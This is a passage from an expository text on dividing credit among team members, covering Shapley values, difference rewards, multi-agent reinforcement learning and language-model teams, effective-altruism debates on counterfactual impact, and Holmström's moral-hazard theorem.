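- *Nullity*: a helper who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: if the team does two separate jobs, a helper's credit for both together is the sum of its credits for each.

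Efficiency holds because, in any one order, the helpers' contributions add up to the full increase in benefit from v(∅) to v(N), so their averages over all orders do too. Difference rewards satisfy symmetry, nullity and additivity but fail efficiency. An equal split fails only nullity, since it also rewards a helper who adds nothing to any group.

### One key and two carriers

Suppose the medicine is in a locked store. A has the only key, and either B or C can carry the medicine to the recipient. Any group with A and at least one carrier produces a benefit of 10, and any other group produces nothing. All three helpers turn up.

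| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (the average)** | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| **Credit in a difference reward** | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The difference rewards add up to 10 here only because A is essential and the carriers are redundant. Without C, A and B would each get a difference reward of 10, for a total of 20, while the Shapley value would give them 5 each. C's arrival raises A's Shapley share from 5 to 6.67, because A no longer depends on B, and lowers B's from 5 to 1.67, although the recipient's benefit stays the same.

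C gets 1.67 for turning up when B could have carried the medicine alone. That is arguably fair, since C was as useful as B. But it is a questionable incentive, because the trip costs C only 1, so C gains by making an unnecessary trip. Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values should guide helpers' choices at all. Holmström proved that when effort is hidden, a rule that divides exactly the whole benefit among the helpers generally cannot give every helper the right incentive.

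A helper also learns less about its situation from a Shapley payment than from a difference reward. Two helpers who lift the crate together get 5 each, and so do two helpers who bring duplicate doses. A helper can't tell from the payment alone whether its help was needed.

### Sampling the orders

Three helpers can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and each extra helper doubles the number. Ten helpers form 1,024 groups and 20 form more than a million. If the designer has to rerun a simulator or a team of language models for every group, the exact calculation soon becomes impossible. The usual shortcut is to sample orders:

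1. Put the helpers in a random order.
2. Start with no helpers, add them one at a time, and run the situation again after each addition.
3. Credit each helper with the change that followed its arrival.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the results.

One order takes about n runs and produces a figure for every helper. With 20 helpers, 300 orders take about 6,000 runs instead of 1,048,576.

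As with replays, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the example with the key, B adds 10 in one order out of six, so its contribution has a standard deviation of about 3.7. After 100 random orders, the standard error is 0.37, which is large compared with B's true share of 1.67. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,400 orders. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose this method for teams of language models and expect a few hundred orders to be enough to rank the agents reliably. That many orders would easily separate A from B here, but a designer who uses the estimates to set rewards needs more precision than one who only wants a ranking.

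Running each order backwards as well gives better estimates for the same number of runs. If A joins first in one order, it joins last in the reverse, so a result that is too high tends to be paired with one that is too low. In this example, pairing the orders halves the variance of A's estimate and cuts B's by a fifth.

Estimates from whole orders still add up to exactly 10, because the contributions add up to 10 in every order. A designer who draws separate random groups for each helper loses this guarantee and can get the weights wrong. If every group that leaves out a given helper is equally likely, the averages in the example are 7.5 for A and 2.5 for each carrier, which add up to 12.5 instead of 10. The designer can get the right averages by first picking the size of the group, with every size equally likely, and then picking a random group of that size.

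### What "without this helper" means

To compute Shapley values, the designer has to imagine the team without most of its members, not just without one, and the few who remain might behave quite differently.

Suppose B and C would force the lock if A were absent, spoiling some of the medicine and leaving the recipient with a benefit of 6. If the designer holds their actual behaviour fixed, B and C wait outside a locked door, their group is worth 0, and A's share is 6.67. If the designer lets them react, their group is worth 6, A's share falls to 4.67, and B and C get 2.67 each. The shares add up to 10 in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the total which assumption the designer made.

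Yang, Mallick and colleagues suggest a procedure for language models. In their example, a planner proposes the steps of a data analysis, a database agent runs the queries, and an analyst interprets the results. To find out what a smaller group would have done, the designer replays the conversation up to the first turn of a missing agent. From then on, the remaining agents write new messages with the same random seeds, and a stand-in output replaces each message from a missing agent. The remaining agents can therefore react to an absence from that turn on, but the planner's opening message stays the same even if it would have planned differently for a team with no database agent.

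The stand-in could be an agent that always returns an empty table, or a weaker model of the same kind. The choice can affect the agent's credit more than anything the agent did. Suppose a team scores 0.9 with a large chemistry model, 0.7 with a small one and 0.1 with an agent that returns nothing. The large model adds 0.2 if the stand-in is the small model and 0.8 if it is the agent that returns nothing. Yang, Mallick and colleagues warn that a stand-in that is too weak makes specialists look disproportionately valuable.

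They also state that the credits add up to the team's score, but this holds only if a team of only stand-ins scores zero. The efficiency property makes the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅), where v(N) is the real team's score and v(∅) is the score of the all-stand-in team. If weaker models in every role would have scored 0.6 and the real team scored 0.9, the credits add up to 0.3. A designer who has to hand out the full 0.9 needs stand-ins that together score zero, even where weaker models would be a more realistic comparison.

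### Shapley credits in simulated battles

Several research groups have trained agents on Shapley values. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained units in small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A critic learned to predict the team's return from every unit's observations and actions. The method removed units by replacing their actions with zeros in the critic's input. For each unit at each step, it sampled five groups of units and averaged how much the unit added to each group's predicted return. Each unit then learned to predict its own credit and chose its actions by that prediction.

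The figures below are average win rates in per cent. Stalkers shoot from a distance, zealots fight at close range, and a colossus is a single powerful unit.

| Battle | Shapley credits | Best other method | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 99 | 100 | 96 |
| 8 marines a side | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side | 60 | 90 | 15 |
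| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots a side | 90 | 80 | 3 |
| The same team against one extra zealot | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Shapley credits did best in the last two battles, where the zealots had to shield the stalkers. Li, Kuang and colleagues say the result with the colossus was poor because every unit had to attack the enemy's colossus first, which left little need for cooperation.

The experiment does not show that the Shapley averaging caused the wins. Li, Kuang and colleagues compared their method with credit computed by removing one unit, without averaging, using the same kind of critic. They reported this comparison only for the three easy battles, not the two hard ones. Averaging improved results in the battles with three and eight marines a side but gave no advantage in the battle with two stalkers and three zealots. They also used the stalker and zealot battle to choose how many groups to sample.

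The credits are also hard to interpret as shares. A removed unit's observations stay in the critic's input, so the unit is still on the battlefield and can draw enemy fire. Zeros do not seem to correspond to any action a unit can take, so the critic has to extrapolate to situations that no recorded game contains. Moghaddasi's critics gave bad credit when they had to extrapolate in this way. Li, Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling slightly breaks efficiency and symmetry, which matters little for training but would matter if the credits set pay.

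*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls Shapley-value methods notoriously unstable, because they must learn the values of so many groups. It proposes training the credits to satisfy the axioms directly instead of computing them from the formula.

### Crediting one agent's actions over time

The formula can also divide credit among the successive actions of a single agent. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) treats each action in a recorded episode as a player. The method picks a random set of actions, replaces them with fresh choices from a baseline policy, and replays the episode. The replay reuses the recorded chance events while the situation and the action match the record, and draws new ones where they differ. The recorded return minus the replayed return is the contribution of the replaced actions.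 Each replay improves the estimate for every action in the episode, so the actions don't need separate sets of replays.

In one test, each episode lasted 100 steps and included a lot of random noise, but only the first action affected the final reward. Agents trained on these credits learned the right first action in every run. Of the standard algorithms, REINFORCE succeeded in about 58% of runs and PPO in about 5%. The extra replay doubled the simulation needed per episode, but the agents needed only a quarter as many episodes as with PPO, so they used half as much simulation in total.

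Another test required up to 25 correct actions in a row, and at every step a tempting shortcut gave less than half as much reward. Every run began with one successful episode in memory. Combining Shapley credits with a memory that favoured episodes containing high-credit actions was the only method that kept working beyond 10 steps. The method replayed each episode 16 times here, so it needed fewer episodes but not less simulation in total. These are small, artificial tasks, and the method needs a simulator.

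Performance fell as chains grew longer, because replacing random actions almost always broke the chain and returned nothing. Teams have the same problem when a job needs all of 20 helpers. In any sampled order, the last helper to join gets credit for the whole benefit of 10 and the others get none, so each helper's share of 0.5 has to be estimated from contributions with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

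Shapley values also depend on the baseline. In a small maze, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline acted at random, all the steps received nearly equal credit. When the baseline could walk towards the goal but ignored walls and keys, the steps after the door received almost no credit, even though the agent's actions were the same.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim also prove that training on their credits leads to the same best policy as training on the original rewards. They normally use the agent's own policy as the baseline. A similar argument works for several helpers who choose independently, if each missing helper is replaced by that helper's usual behaviour. In every imagined group, A's partners then either do what they really did or choose again according to the same habits. Over many days, both give the same average benefit, so A's average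 credit for an action is the average benefit when A takes that action minus the overall average benefit.

Suppose A and B each independently bring medicine on half of all days. The average benefit is 10 when A goes and 5 when A stays home, so A's trip is worth 5.

| Stand-in for a missing helper | A's average credit when it goes | When it stays at home | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its usual behaviour | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
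| Staying at home | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

If the stand-in is usual behaviour, the gap is correct, but the credits average zero, as they do with the average-action baseline. Using staying at home as the stand-in makes the credits add up to the full benefit, but the gap then overstates the value of going, because A gets half the credit even on days when B has also brought the medicine.

### Teams of language models

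The full formula takes little computation when each agent contributes a list of findings. In one experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), teams of four or eight small language models searched a shared set of documents for pairs that contradict each other. The team's answer combined everything its members reported. The designer can work out what a smaller group would have achieved by deleting the missing members' findings and scoring the list again, without running any model. With eight agents, that means scoring only 256 lists.

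The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported pairs that are correct) with recall (the share of real contradictions that the team found). If the team reports r pairs, h of them correct, and there are t real contradictions, F1 is 2h/(r + t). If there are four contradictions and A and B both report the same correct one, the team scores 2/5 = 0.4, and each gets 0.2. If B also reports a wrong pair, the team's score falls to 2/6 = 0.33. A still gets 0.2, but B gets 0.13, so the whole loss falls on B. Under a shared reward, both would lose 0.07, and training would discourage what A wrote as well.

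The credit that He and colleagues used in training was a blend. Half of each positive Shapley share went to the members whose messages its owner had cited, and a quarter of the final weight was on the team's score. After 40 training steps, the results on new material were as follows, in per cent:

| Training signal | Precision, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
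| None (untrained) | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Shared team reward | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Credit based on Shapley values | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Agents trained on their own or the team's success reported many more wrong pairs. He et al. explain that F1 rises whenever an agent adds a finding whose chance of being right is more than half the current score. At an F1 of 10%, a guess with a 6% chance of being right is worth adding, and an agent that scores low on its own has even more reason to guess. Shapley-based credit clearly improved precision, but with eight agents it raised F1 by only 0.6 points over no training. The experiment does not show that averaging over groups was necessary, because it did not test a difference reward, which would also have penalized B for its wrong pair.

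*Who Deserves the Reward?* uses the Shapley name for a simpler calculation. Its method, SHARP, trains both a planner that hands out subtasks and the workers that carry them out. A worker's credit is the accuracy of the final answer minus its accuracy with that worker's part masked and everything else unchanged. This is the same credit as a difference reward, and it would be 10, 0 and 0 in the example with the key. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) more cautiously calls it a "Shapley-style marginal term". The planner gets a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero, so this part of its reward does not penalise it for calling a harmful worker.

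On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, *Who Deserves the Reward?* reports a score of 47.0 without these credits, 47.6 with credit for only the planner, 48.0 for only the workers, and 50.8 for both. The share of worker calls that improved the answer rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. These results support assigning credit by removing one agent at a time, but they are not evidence for the Shapley value.

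The framework of Yang, Mallick and colleagues does use the full formula, but it is a proposal without experiments. It goes one step further than the other methods by dividing an agent's credit φ among the k messages the agent wrote. A judge, which could be another language model, labels each message s = +1 if it pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it pushed the other way, and 0 if it did neither. The message then receives

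φ · [1/k + λ(s − s̄)],

where s̄ is the agent's average label and λ sets how much the labels matter. Suppose an agent with a credit of 0.6 wrote three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ = 0.25, they receive 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.6. A judge's mistake can move credit between one agent's messages but cannot take any from another agent.

When the team fails, the score is zero and there is nothing to divide. In that case, Yang, Mallick and colleagues look for the first message that put the team off course and train the agent to prefer a better one. They propose a binary search, in which a judge checks whether the conversation was still on track halfway through, then repeats the check within the half that should contain the error. This takes about six checks for 64 messages. But the search can miss the first error if a later message repaired it, because the judge would find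 the conversation on track at the halfway point. They do plan to reward repairs made after the error that the search finds.

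## Whether fair shares lead to the right choices

Shapley values divide a benefit after the helpers have produced it. They may or may not lead helpers to choose the acts that do the most good, if each helper tries to raise its own Shapley value. People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, have argued about this for years, because many donors and charities work on the same problems and must each decide where their money will help most.

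### The case for maximising shares

Sempere, in *Shapley values* (2019), argued that donors should maximise their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual impact. Counterfactual impact is the same quantity as the credit in a difference reward.

In an example that Sempere credits to Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each.

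| Where the money goes | Total value | Counterfactual impact of each donor | Shapley value of each donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund P | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Alice funds Q, Bob funds R | 20 | 10 | 10 |

P fails unless both donors contribute, so each can claim the full 15, and their claims add up to twice the real total. Each donor also has a higher counterfactual impact in the worse of the two outcomes, whereas Shapley values rank the outcomes correctly.

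Sempere's second example is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

In the first example, the danger arises when the donors plan together, because both would get more credit by agreeing on P. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise their counterfactual impact would end up funding P, but this need not happen when they choose separately, because neither can move from one row of the table to the other alone. If Bob funds R, Alice adds nothing by giving to P and 10 by giving to Q, so she funds Q. If Bob funds P, she adds 15 by joining him and only 10 by funding Q, so she joins him. Both outcomes are stable, and the donors cannot tell from their counterfactual impact which one to aim for.

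The same is true of Sempere's larger example, in which 20 people can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or work separately on projects worth 10 each, for a total of 200. Each person's counterfactual impact is 100 in the joint project and 10 alone, while the Shapley values are 5 and 10. But someone who expects the other 19 to work alone adds nothing by choosing the joint project.

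### Competitive altruism

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023), David Manheim argued that counterfactual reasoning was making effective altruists worse at cooperating with everyone else. An organisation that counts only its own counterfactual impact would rather have someone else pay for a good project, so that it can spend its own money on other things. It therefore tries to get other funders to pay instead of planning with them to do the most good overall.

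His main example is the COVID-19 vaccines that Western regulators approved in late 2020. In hindsight, AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna each seem to have made little difference, because the other two would have been available anyway, yet the three together were enormously valuable.

Manheim does not think forecasting solves this. If each of three teams has an independent 50% chance of success, each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Crediting each team with 12.5% of a vaccine's value gives a total of 37.5%, although there is an 87.5% chance that at least one team succeeds. Funders who valued every team this way might fund none of them.

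One commenter, tobycrisford, replied that the 12.5% figure assumes the other two teams will certainly try. If they will, the figure is correct, because that is all a third attempt adds. If they are making the same calculation and may drop out, the figure is too low. A team adds 50% if both of the others drop out.

Another commenter, MichaelStJules, concluded that counterfactual reasoning is sound and that the errors come from predicting other people's behaviour badly. On this view, Shapley values are a way to assign credit, not to make choices. They always add up to the total value, so a funder who wants to maximise their sum must predict the total anyway and doesn't need the individual shares. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) also defends counterfactual reasoning, arguing that if two people save two lives that neither could have saved alone, and each would have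 acted whatever the other did, each should count two lives, not one.

Manheim conceded in the comments that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but objected that the advice to "just model counterfactuals better" amounts to telling people to get the right answer. This is a fair objection because a funder usually knows far less about other funders' plans than about its own.

### A case where the two measures disagree

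In the same discussion, tobycrisford gave a version of the vaccine example in which the two measures differ. A working vaccine is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2 and has a 50% chance of success.

| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Total value | Added by the last team, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

When all three teams try, each has a Shapley value of 7/3 − 2 = 1/3. A team that stays out gets 0. If every team joins whenever its Shapley value is positive, all three will try and the total value will be 1. If a team instead considers what its own attempt would change, it will stay out when the other two are trying, because a third attempt would lower the total value from 2 to 1.

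Vasco Grilo, another commenter, objected that a positive Shapley value shows only that acting is better than doing nothing, and that a real team would compare acting with its other options. But in this case doing nothing is the better option for the third team, even though its Shapley value for acting is positive.

Counterfactual reasoning also has a weakness here, because the teams must settle who stays out. If each wrongly expects the other two to go ahead, all three stay out and the total is 0, which is the outcome Manheim feared. Teams with the same goals can avoid this by talking to one another, as tobycrisford suggests.

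Even if the teams can't talk, accurate forecasts are enough to beat the Shapley rule. If each team tries with a probability of 59%, and all three know this, an attempt adds about 2 on average. This equals its cost, so no team has a reason to change its behaviour. The average total value is about 1.66, which is less than the 2 they could reach by coordinating but more than the 1 they get when all three try.

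### What the helpers could have done instead

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) quotes and answers a simpler objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to project P. Alice can complete P, for a total value of 15, or fund Q, for a total of 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, so she funds Q, which produces 5 less than completing P would. Ord suggests treating Bob's payment as a fact about the world and calculating Shapley values only for people who haven't yet decided. Alice is then the only such person, and her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

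Sempere replies that this policy invites manipulation. If Bob loves P, he can pay early and draw Alice's money to it, which leaves a total of 15 when 20 was possible. Sempere traces the disagreement to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. If Alice considers only what her act will cause, Bob's payment is already fixed. Sempere prefers theories on which she chooses a general policy, which other people may already have predicted and responded to. Manheim makes the point more practically: a large funder never really moves last, because other funders will see what it did and adjust next year. But Alice's choice affects next year's funding, so a counterfactual comparison can include that effect if it covers a long enough period.

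Another fix is to consider what people could have done elsewhere. The philosopher Derek Parfit criticised the "share-of-the-total" view. Carter explains in *Dilemmas* that, on this view, two people who save 100 lives together each get credit for 50. In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, you and three others can save 100 people, but only if all four of you go. You could instead save 50 other people by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue is 25, so if you maximise your share, you will save the 50 and leave the 100 to die.

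Sempere shows that the Shapley value passes this test if the calculation includes the 50 people you could have saved alone. You then add 50 if you join the team first, second or third, and 100 if you join last, for an average of 62.5. If you go off alone, you add 50 in every order, so joining the rescue is the better choice.

It works because your actual choice now affects only the value of the full team. The values of the smaller groups depend on what their members could have done, which stays the same whatever you choose. Adding the last member to a team of n has a weight of 1/n in the formula, so

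your Shapley value = (total value)/n + a term that your choice cannot change.

Joining the rescue raises the total by 50 and your Shapley value by 50/4 = 12.5. Like the shared reward, a reward of this form rises exactly when total value does. But it requires the designer to reward people for what they could have done, even when they stay out. In the vaccine example, a team now gets 2/3 if it stays out while the other two try, and 1/3 if it makes the third attempt, which is the right incentive.

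Sempere had become less enthusiastic by 2020. He distinguished between coordinating with people, rewarding them, punishing them, giving them incentives and dividing the credit, and he warned that Shapley values are imperfect for the social purposes on this list. In one of his puzzles, two organisations rescue 30 puppies, and the rescue needs both of them, so each gets credit for 15. If one of them spins off its towel department as a third organisation, and the rescue needs all three, each gets 10. The two parts of the divided organisation now get 20 between them, although the total rescued is still 30. The shares also do not depend on effort. If Peter only phones Anna about a project and she supplies all the money and work, each gets half the credit, provided the project needed both of them.

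Fair shares can also give some helpers a reason to exclude others. In the earlier example with the locked store, A has the only key and either B or C can carry the medicine. A and B have a combined Shapley value of 8.33, but they could have produced the whole benefit of 10 without C. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026), which divides payments among people whose work contributes to AI-generated content, uses the *least core* instead. This is the division that minimises the largest shortfall between what any group receives and what it could have achieved alone. With the locked store, it gives A the whole 10. With two duplicate doses of medicine, it gives each helper 5, as the Shapley value does, so it still rewards the unnecessary trip.

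### Averages and thresholds

The reply that donors should predict other people better works only if donors have something to base their predictions on. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticise charity evaluators for *myopic marginalism*, the shortcut of assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one, or as the average dollar so far. This is reasonable for bednets, since one more net does roughly as much good as the one before.

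Rewarding helpers only for the benefit they caused can lead to the wrong choice when there is no benefit until more than one person helps. In one example, a farmer needs to move a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person, so the first worker would move nothing. If she assumes that the next worker will also move nothing, she never hires anyone, and the lump stays in her field.

The same mistake is easy to make with medicine. Suppose a cure worth 10 requires seven doses, and each costs 1 to deliver. After six doses, both the average benefit and the benefit of the last dose are 0, so a designer who extrapolates from either figure will stop just before the dose that adds 10. After the seventh, the average is 10/7, or about 1.43, which is more than a dose costs, so the same designer will order an eighth, which adds nothing. If seven helpers brought one dose each, 1.43 is also each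 helper's Shapley value, so a fair share of the past benefit is not a reliable estimate of what the next delivery will add.

A designer who knows that the cure takes seven doses can avoid these errors. Côté and Steuwer are more concerned with cases where nobody knows the threshold. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China because a family that gave it up alone would have harmed its daughters' chances of marriage. Once enough families stopped, the practice collapsed within a generation. Persuading the first few families did little good or even left them worse off, while persuading the family that tipped the balance brought the whole benefit.

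Côté and Steuwer accept that Shapley values could in principle handle such cases, but calculating them requires knowing what every possible group would achieve. They conclude that evaluators cannot reliably compare a campaign against a harmful custom with a programme that hands out bednets. A low measured return before the tipping point is not evidence against the campaign, because it would be low at that stage however valuable success would be.

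Difference rewards face the same lack of information. If the threshold were equally likely to be any number of families from 1 to 100, the first family to stop would have a 1% chance of reaching it. After 60 families had stopped without effect, the next would have a 1 in 40 chance. The estimated value of one more family stopping would therefore rise with each failure, while extrapolating from those failures would put it at zero. Côté and Steuwer doubt that knowing only the possible range is enough to support such estimates.

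### A theorem about fair credit

Fair shares can lead to bad choices even when the designer knows what every group would achieve. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study a creator who can reach the same result in several ways, such as a software engineer who can use somebody else's library or write the same feature themselves.

In a version with two helpers, A can solve the recipient's problem by passing on B's fix, worth 10, or by supplying its own, worth 1. Costs are left out. The table gives the value each group contributes under each option.

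| Group | A passes on B's fix | A supplies its own fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 10 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 1 |

A credit rule takes this table and A's choice, and gives each helper a credit of zero or more. Three of Shapley's axioms carry over with small changes. Efficiency applies to the value of the chosen option. Nullity applies to a helper who adds nothing to any group under any option, and additivity applies to two tables added together cell by cell.

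Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no rule can satisfy all three and also guarantee that the creator earns most by choosing the best option. (They exclude creators who add nothing under any option, since nullity gives them zero whatever they choose.) The proof takes four steps:

1. Split the table into two. The first keeps the column that A chose and has zeros in the other column. The second keeps the column that A did not choose and has zeros in the chosen one.
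2. In the second table, the chosen option is worth nothing. By efficiency the credits add up to 0, and none of them can be negative, so every credit is 0.
3. By additivity, A's credit for the full table is its credit for the first table plus 0. The option that A did not choose therefore has no effect on its credit.
4. If A passes on B's fix, A adds nothing to any group in the first table, so by nullity its credit is 0. If A supplies its own fix, B adds nothing in the first table, so B's credit is 0 and A gets the whole value of 1.

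A earns 1 for its own fix and 0 for B's, so it supplies its own, and the recipient loses 9. A would do the same if its fix were worth only 0.01, so the recipient can lose almost the whole benefit.

Additivity is the easiest of the three conditions to reject, so Doron-Arad and Mossel also prove the result with a weaker one called *submodularity*. Write φ for a helper's credit. For any two tables v and w, submodularity requires

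φ(v ∨ w) + φ(v ∧ w) ≤ φ(v) + φ(w),

where v ∨ w takes the larger number in each cell and v ∧ w takes the smaller. The idea is that overlapping contributions should not earn extra credit when the designer considers them together. The two tables from step 1 never both have a positive number in the same cell. Taking the larger numbers therefore gives back the full table, and taking the smaller ones gives only zeros. It follows that no helper's credit for the full table can exceed its credit for the first table. Both sets of credits add up to the same total, so no helper's credit can be lower either, and step 3 holds as before.

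If the designer also requires symmetry, only the Shapley value of the chosen column satisfies the original three conditions, so the theorem applies directly to Shapley values.

The example is extreme because B's fix needs nothing from A. If the recipient could get B's fix only through A, each agent would have a Shapley value of 5, and A would pass the fix on rather than accept 1 for its own. But if A's own fix were worth 6, A would still use it instead of B's, and the recipient would lose 4. Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that when the two fixes are equally good, A can get all the credit for redoing the work and none for using B's.

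### What a designer can give up

A difference reward with a fixed baseline does not satisfy efficiency. If the baseline is K, A's credit is 10 − K for passing on B's fix and 1 − K for supplying its own, so A gets 9 more credit for passing on B's fix, whatever K is.

If the recipient would have had nothing without A, K is 0, and A and B each get 10 when A passes on B's fix, as they did for lifting the crate together. If B's fix would have reached the recipient anyway, K is 10, and A gets 0 for passing it on and −9 for replacing it.

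Doron-Arad and Mossel keep efficiency and nullity but give up submodularity, and therefore additivity too. Their rule divides the value equally among all helpers who could have added something under at least one option. A and B both qualify, so each gets 5 if A relays B's fix and 0.5 if A supplies its own. A now prefers the better fix, because its choice does not change the number of helpers sharing the credit. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to scientific citation, which acknowledges earlier work without giving each source a numerical weight.

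But the rule gives B 0.5 even when nobody uses its fix. If ten other people also had fixes that A could have passed on, A's share of the 10 would fall from 5 to 0.83. Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that other rules work too, including one that gives larger shares to helpers who could have contributed more alone. In this example, that rule gives A 1.54 for passing on B's fix and 0.15 for its own.

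The theorem also does not rule out Sempere's method, which counts what people could have done elsewhere. If the designer always values A alone at 1 and B alone at 10, A's Shapley value is 0.5 when it passes on B's fix and −4 when it supplies its own. These credits add up correctly and favour the better fix, but one of them is negative, which Doron-Arad and Mossel's model does not allow.

These calculations leave out A's effort. Suppose passing on B's fix takes A 6 more units of effort than supplying its own, perhaps because A has to learn how B's fix works. The recipient gains 9, so the extra effort is worthwhile. A difference reward also rises by 9, which more than makes up for A's extra effort. Under the equal split, A's reward rises by only 4.5, so A supplies its own, worse fix.

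## Free-riding on other helpers' costly work

A helper bears the whole burden of its own effort, but when a rule divides the benefit among the team, the helper gets only part of what its effort adds. If that part doesn't make up for the effort, the helper will leave useful work undone, even if it knows exactly how useful the work is.

Suppose A and B can each add 5 to the recipient's welfare at a cost of 3. A sponsor can see the total but not who worked, and splits the total equally. The table shows what A and B have left after their costs.

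| | B works | B is idle |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 2, 2 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A is idle | 2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, working raises A's share by 2.5 but costs A 3, so A stays idle. B reasons the same way, so the recipient gets nothing, although both helpers would be better off if both worked.

No other way of dividing the total would get both to work. For A to work alongside B, the sponsor must pay A at least 3 more when the total is 10 than when it is 5, and the same goes for B. Total pay must therefore fall by at least 6 when one helper stops working. But if the sponsor always pays out exactly the total, it falls by only 5.

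### Holmström's theorem

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this result. "Moral hazard" is the economists' term for the problem of motivating someone whose costly effort others cannot see. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of teaching notes that fill gaps in Holmström's proof, lists the assumptions:

- There are at least two agents, and each can choose any amount of effort from zero upwards.
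- Output rises smoothly with each agent's effort, without increasing returns.
- Each agent wants its pay minus the cost of its effort to be as high as possible. The cost rises smoothly, and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before.
- The efforts that maximise output minus total costs give a positive surplus and require some work from everyone.
- Pay depends only on total output, and the payments always add up to exactly that output. An agent's pay can be negative, which amounts to a fine.

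Under these assumptions, no pay rule makes the best efforts an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The proof has four steps:

1. Consider a small fall in output, ε. Any one of the n agents could cause it by working slightly less, and the pay rule cannot tell which of them did.
2. To deter an agent from doing this, its pay must fall by at least the cost it would save.
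3. At the best effort levels, the last bit of effort costs about as much as it adds, so each agent would save about ε.
4. Deterring all n agents therefore requires total pay to fall by about nε. But total pay equals output, which falls by only ε.

Border points out that a shorter proof, using the slope of the pay rule, would cover only smooth rules. The argument above also covers rules that cut pay suddenly below some level of output, so a designer can't use one to get around the result.

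The theorem does not imply that everyone will be idle. If working cost each helper 2 in the example, the equal split would pay each of them 2.5 for it, and both would work. Helpers who can adjust their effort gradually will still leave out the last part of it, because they bear the full cost of that part and get only a share of what it adds.

### Someone to absorb the difference

The obstacle disappears if payments don't have to equal output. Border gives a rule that pays each agent a fixed bonus if output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. Suppose the sponsor pays each helper 4 if the total is 10. When B works, A nets 4 − 3 = 1 by working and 0 by staying idle, so A works. The sponsor keeps 2 when both work and 5 when only one does.

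But if B is idle, A can't earn the bonus alone, so both staying idle is also an equilibrium. The sponsor can avoid this by paying each helper the whole total and charging each a fixed fee of 5. Working then raises a helper's pay by 5, whatever the other does. If both work, the sponsor pays out 20 and collects 10 in fees, for a net payment of 10. The fee plays the same role as the fixed baseline in a difference reward.

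Holmström concludes that a team needs someone to run a scheme in which the payments to members do not add up to the team's output. In his view, this gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships, which distribute the output among the people who produce it.

The party that absorbs the difference can also have bad incentives. Under the bonus rule, the sponsor earns 3 more when one helper fails. It could secretly pay A 2 to stay idle, which is more than the 1 A gains from working. The sponsor would still gain 1, while B would work and get nothing. A designer should therefore give any leftover money to someone who cannot influence the helpers.

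*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) mentions repeating the work as another known remedy. Suppose A and B split the total equally every day, and each stops working for good once the other has been idle. If A is idle, it gains 0.5 today but loses 2 on every later day. A therefore keeps working if it values tomorrow's reward at least a fifth as much as today's.

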